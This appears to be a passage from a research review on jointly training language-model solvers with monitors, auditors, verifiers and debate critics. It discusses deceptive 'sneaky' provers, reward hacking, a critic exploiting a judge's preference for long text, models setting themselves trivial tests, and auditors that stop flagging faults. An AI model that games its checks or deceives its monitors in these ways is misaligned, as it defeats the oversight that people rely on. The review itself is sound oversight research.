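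The human can let the monitor approve or block the agent, with a default action of ½ if it blocks. The human can also let the monitor choose which actions to permit, or let it set the agent's reward. A monitor that sets the reward can give a reward of $-2(b-w)a$ for action $a$, which makes the agent's best choice $z+w$, the monitor's preferred action. The human then loses $w^2$. The table shows the human's average loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

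| What the monitor controls | Loss with an unbiased agent | Loss with an agent of bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, the human should let the monitor control only approval. Between 9% and 12%, the human should let the monitor control permissions, and above 12%, the human should let it set the reward. A more biased monitor should get less power.

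Bergemann and colleagues also found a way to use the monitor's knowledge without giving its bias any influence. The monitor must choose from a menu in which each reward cancels one possible value of $b$, so its choice amounts to a report of the agent's bias. If the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1, the monitor would like to report 0.2 so that the agent chooses $z+0.1$. To prevent this, every reward on the menu makes certain extreme actions attractive to an agent whose bias the monitor has misreported.

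Suppose one of those extreme actions is 1.6. If the monitor falsely reports 0.2, the agent takes that action whenever $z$ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.03, compared with 0.01 if it tells the truth, so it reports honestly and the agent chooses exactly $z$. The human needs only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias to build the menu.

Under this menu, an honest mistake also has the same effect as a lie. A monitor that misreads the agent's bias by 0.1 sends the agent to an extreme action one time in ten. Real monitors infer a model's aims from incomplete evidence, so the assumption that they know $b$ exactly is the hardest to satisfy.

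### Monitors and earlier incentive methods

The two-action agent keeps earning its bonus for C no matter how often it chooses C. But an auditor is rewarded for finding faults, and when it deters cheating, it removes the faults it would be rewarded for finding. Agarwal and colleagues saw this with language models under one fixed reward, where the auditor almost stopped flagging as correct solutions became common.

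A monitor's reports also determine another agent's reward and much of what the principal knows. In LIO's Cleanup experiments, the harvester could see whether its partner had removed any waste. A principal that relies on an auditor instead sees the auditor's verdicts, which are equally clean whether the auditor has stopped looking or the solver never cheats.

Agarwal and colleagues say the main difference is that earlier work on incentive learning and dynamic rewards considers "stationary target policies for the solver". If this means that the recipient's policy stays fixed, it is wrong about LIO, which they cite, and about MetaGrad, because the recipients in both keep learning throughout. If it means that the principal steers towards behaviour chosen in advance, it describes Zhang and colleagues' work on no-regret learners but not LIO or MetaGrad, which are designed to raise a return, whatever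 behaviour achieves it. The description suits PARL better, because PARL's formula assumes that the agent has finished learning under each reward. Agarwal and colleagues' own survey of related work also lists methods that adapt incentives while the agents play.

There is still a good reason not to apply MetaGrad unchanged to a solver and its auditor. Suppose a planner tries to improve the solver's behaviour by looking one update ahead, as MetaGrad does. A heavier penalty pushes the solver's next update towards good behaviour. A larger catch reward changes only the auditor's next update, and the solver does not respond until the update after that, so the planner's gradient for the catch reward is zero. The planner would keep raising the penalty and never adjust the catch reward, even though only the catch reward changes the solver's equilibrium behaviour. It would have to look two updates ahead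 to see the catch reward improve the solver's behaviour, and three to see the solver respond to an auditor that a heavier penalty had made less vigilant.

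## Can the rewards of a solver and its monitor be adapted together?

Most researchers who train a solver and a monitor together choose a reward for each role at the start and keep it fixed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a method that changes both rewards during training. The resulting model submitted less than half as many wrong programs as models trained on fixed rewards, but the experiments do not show that choosing the rewards adaptively was the reason.

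### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game with fixed, partly opposed rewards. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there and answer no if there was no plus sign. The verifier could therefore use the prover's message without relying on the prover to be honest.

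The same rewards can fail if the players commit to their strategies in the wrong order. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to say "no" more accurately. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium checks reliably. If both choose at once, reliable checking is one equilibrium, but in another the verifier ignores the prover.

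*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to language models. A large model solved grade-school maths problems in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from labelled examples of both. As training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained on correctness alone, a drop in accuracy known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier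 to check.

### Checkers for mathematics and code

In *RL Tango* (2025), Zha, Gao and colleagues trained both the solver and its verifier by reinforcement learning. The solver earned 1 for a correct final answer, with a small bonus for each reasoning step the verifier judged right and a small penalty for each it judged wrong. The verifier earned 1 if its overall verdict matched the known answer, and a smaller reward for following the required format. With GRPO, the solver averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks when trained with the verifier and 37.0% without it. On AIME 2025, a hard competition with 30 problems, it scored 20% instead of 10%, a difference of only three problems.

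Early in training, when most solutions are wrong, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right, and Zha and colleagues found that theirs quickly collapsed to doing so. They fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The weights become more equal as the solver improves, so even this system adjusts the verifier's training signal to the solver's behaviour, using a rule set in advance.

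In coding, a unit test checks a program by running it on one input and comparing the result with the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and unit tests for them. The reward for a test grows with the number of wrong programs that fail it, as long as all the correct programs pass, and is negative if a correct program fails. A simpler reward, which is 1 if every correct program passes, encourages tests that any program would pass. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests they faced, compared with 36.5% under the paper's reward.

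If the same model writes both the program and the tests, and can see the program while writing them, it can earn reward by setting itself trivial tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two separate models. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more for tests that are valid and that the coder fails. A seven-billion-parameter coder trained this way averaged 70.72% on three benchmarks, compared with 70.37% for one trained on human-written tests. The gap is too small to show that the trained tester is better than people, but matching them would still save a lot of work. The method still needs a correct reference program for every problem to decide which tests are valid.

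The tester's reward gives equal weight to validity and difficulty. In trials with a smaller model, rewarding difficulty alone made training unstable and cut the tester's combined score for accuracy and fault-finding from 7.14 to 3.94. Rewarding validity alone produced trivial tests.

Unlike the auditor in an inspection game, these checkers cannot respond to a better solver by checking less often. The verifier in *RL Tango* has to judge every solution, and the tester in *Code-A1* has to write exactly five tests, although either may check badly.

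### Debate as a fixed pair of rewards

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. A separate, weaker judge with fixed weights then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. Neither reward used the true answer.

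Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With one, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on true answers. The stability matters more than the two points, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training. In preliminary trials with a critic not trained alongside the solver, debate did no better than the judge alone.

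Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge voted against the solver. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The opposite happens to an auditor that loses reward for false alarms. The critic has an incentive to object to every solution, so it stays active as the solver improves, but some of its objections are quibbles. The researchers also had to limit its critiques to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. They think training by debate will usually end in such exploitation unless something restrains the players.

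### A controller for both rewards

Agarwal and colleagues gave their auditor a real choice. The solver receives a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. The auditor sees the program and either writes one test meant to expose a fault or abstains. Benchmark tests then establish whether the program was correct. The principal assigns a value to each outcome:

| Outcome | Value to the principal |
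|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged | −1.0 |

Each model trains on a reward profile rather than on these values. A profile is a list of about a dozen numbers, such as the auditor's reward for a catch or the solver's penalty for being caught. There are eight profiles, written in advance. One is the default, and the other seven each change a few of its numbers, for example to reward abstaining more or to penalise missed faults more heavily.

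The case for changing the rewards over time comes from the inspection game, where no fixed rewards can keep the solver and auditor at the principal's ideal, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to act. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models trained by gradient updates change slowly enough for a controller to keep them near this ideal by adjusting the rewards whenever the models start to drift.

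Training has a slow outer loop of 80 iterations. Each has the same steps:

1. The controller picks a profile.
2. The solver trains for 75 GRPO steps while the auditor's weights stay fixed.
3. The auditor trains for 75 steps on the updated solver's programs, while the solver's weights stay fixed.
4. Both models work on held-out problems, and the average value of the outcomes, $y$, goes to the controller.

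Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and carry their weights from one iteration to the next. The loop is slow so that the models can adapt to a profile before the controller evaluates it.

The controller treats the profiles as a bandit problem, as DORB did when choosing among rewards for text generation. Because the models keep changing, it gives less weight to old results. For each profile $a$, it keeps a discounted total of the values observed, $S_a$, and a discounted count of the times it chose that profile, $N_a$. After every iteration it multiplies them all by 0.9, then adds $y$ to the total and 1 to the count of the profile it has just used. To choose the next profile, it draws a random score for each one,

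$$\tilde\mu_a\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{S_a}{N_a},\;\frac{\sigma^2}{N_a+1}\right)$$

and takes the highest. This method is called discounted Thompson sampling. A profile with a high average tends to win, but one that the controller has not tried recently has a wider spread of scores and so still gets a chance.

### Fewer wrong programs, mostly through abstaining

Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. Training with the controller reduced this to 28.6%. Three comparison runs ended between 59.8% and 62.2%: one kept the default profile throughout, one used simple rewards of 0 and 1, and one trained the solver without an auditor. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems outside the training mix, the rate was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with the simple rewards.

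Each method had one main training run, so the published error margins cover the choice of test problems but not variation between runs, which can be large when two models train against each other. The drop from about 60% to 29% is probably too big to be chance alone, but one run is not enough to tell how reliably the method produces it.

Most of the drop came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained solver from abstaining, its programs failed on 58% of the held-out problems, only slightly below the 61.9% before training. On LiveCodeBench they failed on 85%, almost exactly the untrained model's rate. Training had made the solver much better at recognising problems it could not solve, but had improved its programs only a little, if at all. We can infer from these figures that it abstained on roughly a third of the held-out problems.

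The solver mostly abstained on problems it would have failed. When it was forced to answer them, 86% of its answers failed on the held-out problems and 99% failed on LiveCodeBench. A model that declines these problems is better for users who cannot test a program.

However, a solver can achieve a low rate of wrong programs by abstaining on every problem. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of the held-out problems and solved 1.5%. Only 1% of its responses were wrong programs, which would make it the best model by that measure. The reward favoured attempting any problem with more than a 10% chance of success, so the near-total abstention was a failure of learning. A likely cause is that GRPO gets no learning signal once all eight responses to a problem are abstentions.

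### What the principal's value shows

On LiveCodeBench, the system trained with the controller scored lower on the principal's own values than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the trained system's frequent abstentions, which suited the training problems but not the harder new ones. They suggest recalibrating the values for new kinds of problem, or letting the controller keep learning on them.

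Part of the problem is the value table. The paper describes abstaining as preferable to a wrong program, but the table gives 0.1 for abstaining and 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor flags. If the auditor catches a fraction $c$ of wrong programs, submitting one is worth $0.5c-(1-c)$ on average, which exceeds 0.1 when $c$ is above about 73%. A principal with a good auditor would then prefer the solver to submit programs it expects to fail rather than abstain. A lower score on LiveCodeBench may therefore reflect these values more than the model's usefulness.

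The table also makes a modest score easy to reach. With the untrained solver, an auditor that flagged every program would score about 0.20, because 62% of the programs are wrong and flagging each one adds 0.5, while flagging a correct one subtracts 0.3. The final solver and auditor scored 0.21 in one of the paper's tests, with fewer wrong programs and fewer false alarms. That result is much more useful, but the two can't be told apart by score alone.

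### Did choosing the profiles matter?

By the end of training, the controller's estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. It had used each profile 8 to 11 times.

The sampler's settings explain why it spread its choices so evenly. With a discount of 0.9, the eight counts $N_a$ add up to at most 10, or about 1.25 per profile. The paper's table of settings gives $\sigma=0.55$, so a typical random score has a standard deviation of $0.55/\sqrt{2.25}\approx0.37$. That is about 20 times the difference between the highest and lowest estimates, so by then the controller was choosing almost at random. More data would not have helped, because the discount stops the counts from growing. The controller may have favoured some profiles early and others later, which would not be visible in the totals, but the published results don't show this.

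The estimates are also weak evidence about the profiles themselves. The default profile ranked third of the eight, within 0.007 of the best, yet the run that used it throughout had a negative value at every checkpoint. Each iteration starts from weights shaped by all the earlier profiles, and 75 steps change each model only a limited amount. The controller therefore credits a profile with progress that mostly happened before that profile was chosen.

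The order of training adds another error. The solver trains before the auditor in each iteration, so it responds to a more vigilant auditor only in the next iteration. By then a different profile may be in use, and the controller would attribute the solver's response to that profile instead. Like MetaGrad, this controller therefore doesn't account for the solver's delayed response to a larger catch reward, although it waits much longer before evaluating each profile.

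The profiles' average rewards are a simpler explanation for the fall in wrong programs. The table shows the solver's reward for abstaining and for a wrong program that the auditor misses. The last row gives averages over the controller's 80 choices.

| Training | Reward for abstaining | Reward for a missed wrong program | Wrong programs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default profile throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
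| Rewards of 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Solver alone, paid to abstain | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Controller | 0.17 | 0.02 | 28.6% |

Wrong programs became rarer only when the solver got more reward for abstaining than for a wrong program the auditor missed. Under the default profile, the solver could still lose reward if the auditor caught a wrong program, but the auditor soon stopped flagging them. In a check halfway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time, and the solver then lost no reward by guessing. The default profile penalised the auditor by 2 for an unusable test but did not penalise it for abstaining on a wrong program. Another profile in the library did, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test keeping that profile fixed.

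Varying the profiles may still have helped by itself. The solver that trained alone on a constant reward for abstaining collapsed. The solver under the controller trained on some profiles that favoured abstaining and others that favoured guessing, which may have kept it from settling on either. Separating these explanations would take a run that switched profiles at random and another that kept the average profile fixed, but the paper reports neither.

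The paper's ablations test other things. Compared with 80 iterations, 40 longer ones gave better results and 160 shorter ones gave worse, with the total amount of training held roughly constant. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the models need time to adapt to each profile, which is plausible. But running 40 iterations also gives the controller half as many chances to learn which profile is best, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controller's choices drove the improvement.

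They also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. The final solver scored 0.176 on the principal's values with an untrained auditor, while the final auditor scored 0.085 with an untrained solver. Two untrained models scored −0.053. The final solver scored highest, 0.286, with an auditor from iteration 22, so most of the auditor's useful learning happened early. A pair with a smaller auditor of three billion parameters also worked, scoring 0.17.

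The auditor's tests were less useful for repairing programs. When the solver saw the auditor's test and tried again, the pair trained with the controller corrected 10 programs and broke 13. The pair trained on rewards of 0 and 1 corrected 15 and broke 4.

### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

In these experiments, benchmark tests checked every program, so the rewards could always reflect whether the auditor had missed a fault. Outside such benchmarks, the principal usually learns the truth only about answers that someone reviews. If only flagged answers are reviewed, an auditor that never flags anything loses no reward, because the principal never learns of the faults it missed.

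Agarwal and colleagues' random review, in which a judge also checks a fraction $\rho$ of the answers the auditor passes, makes silence risky. Suppose the auditor believes an answer is faulty with probability $x$, and loses $L$ if a review exposes a fault it passed. Staying silent then costs it $\rho Lx$ on average. In the earlier example, where it gains 1 for a catch and loses 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 in effort, flagging is the better choice when

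$$x>\frac{1.2}{2+\rho L}$$

With no random review, the auditor flags an answer only if it estimates at least a 60% chance that the answer is faulty. If the judge reviews 5% of the passed answers and $L$ is 20, the threshold falls to 40%. Lowering it to 10% at the same review rate would require an $L$ of 200. When few answers are reviewed, the penalty must therefore be very large for the auditor to flag answers that are unlikely to be faulty.

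The principal must also avoid treating the reviewed answers as typical. Suppose the auditor flags 100 answers out of 1,000, of which 80 are faulty, and passes 900, of which 45 are faulty. The judge reviews all the flagged answers and 45 of the passed ones, and finds about 82 faults in 145 answers, or 57%. Each passed answer in the review represents 20 passed answers, so weighting it by 20 gives the correct rate of 12.5%. For the same reason, answers that nobody reviewed should not enter the training data as verified.

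The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that their analysis of the inspection game does not directly apply to it. The analysis assumes that an auditor checks good and bad answers equally often, whereas a useful screener flags bad answers more often.
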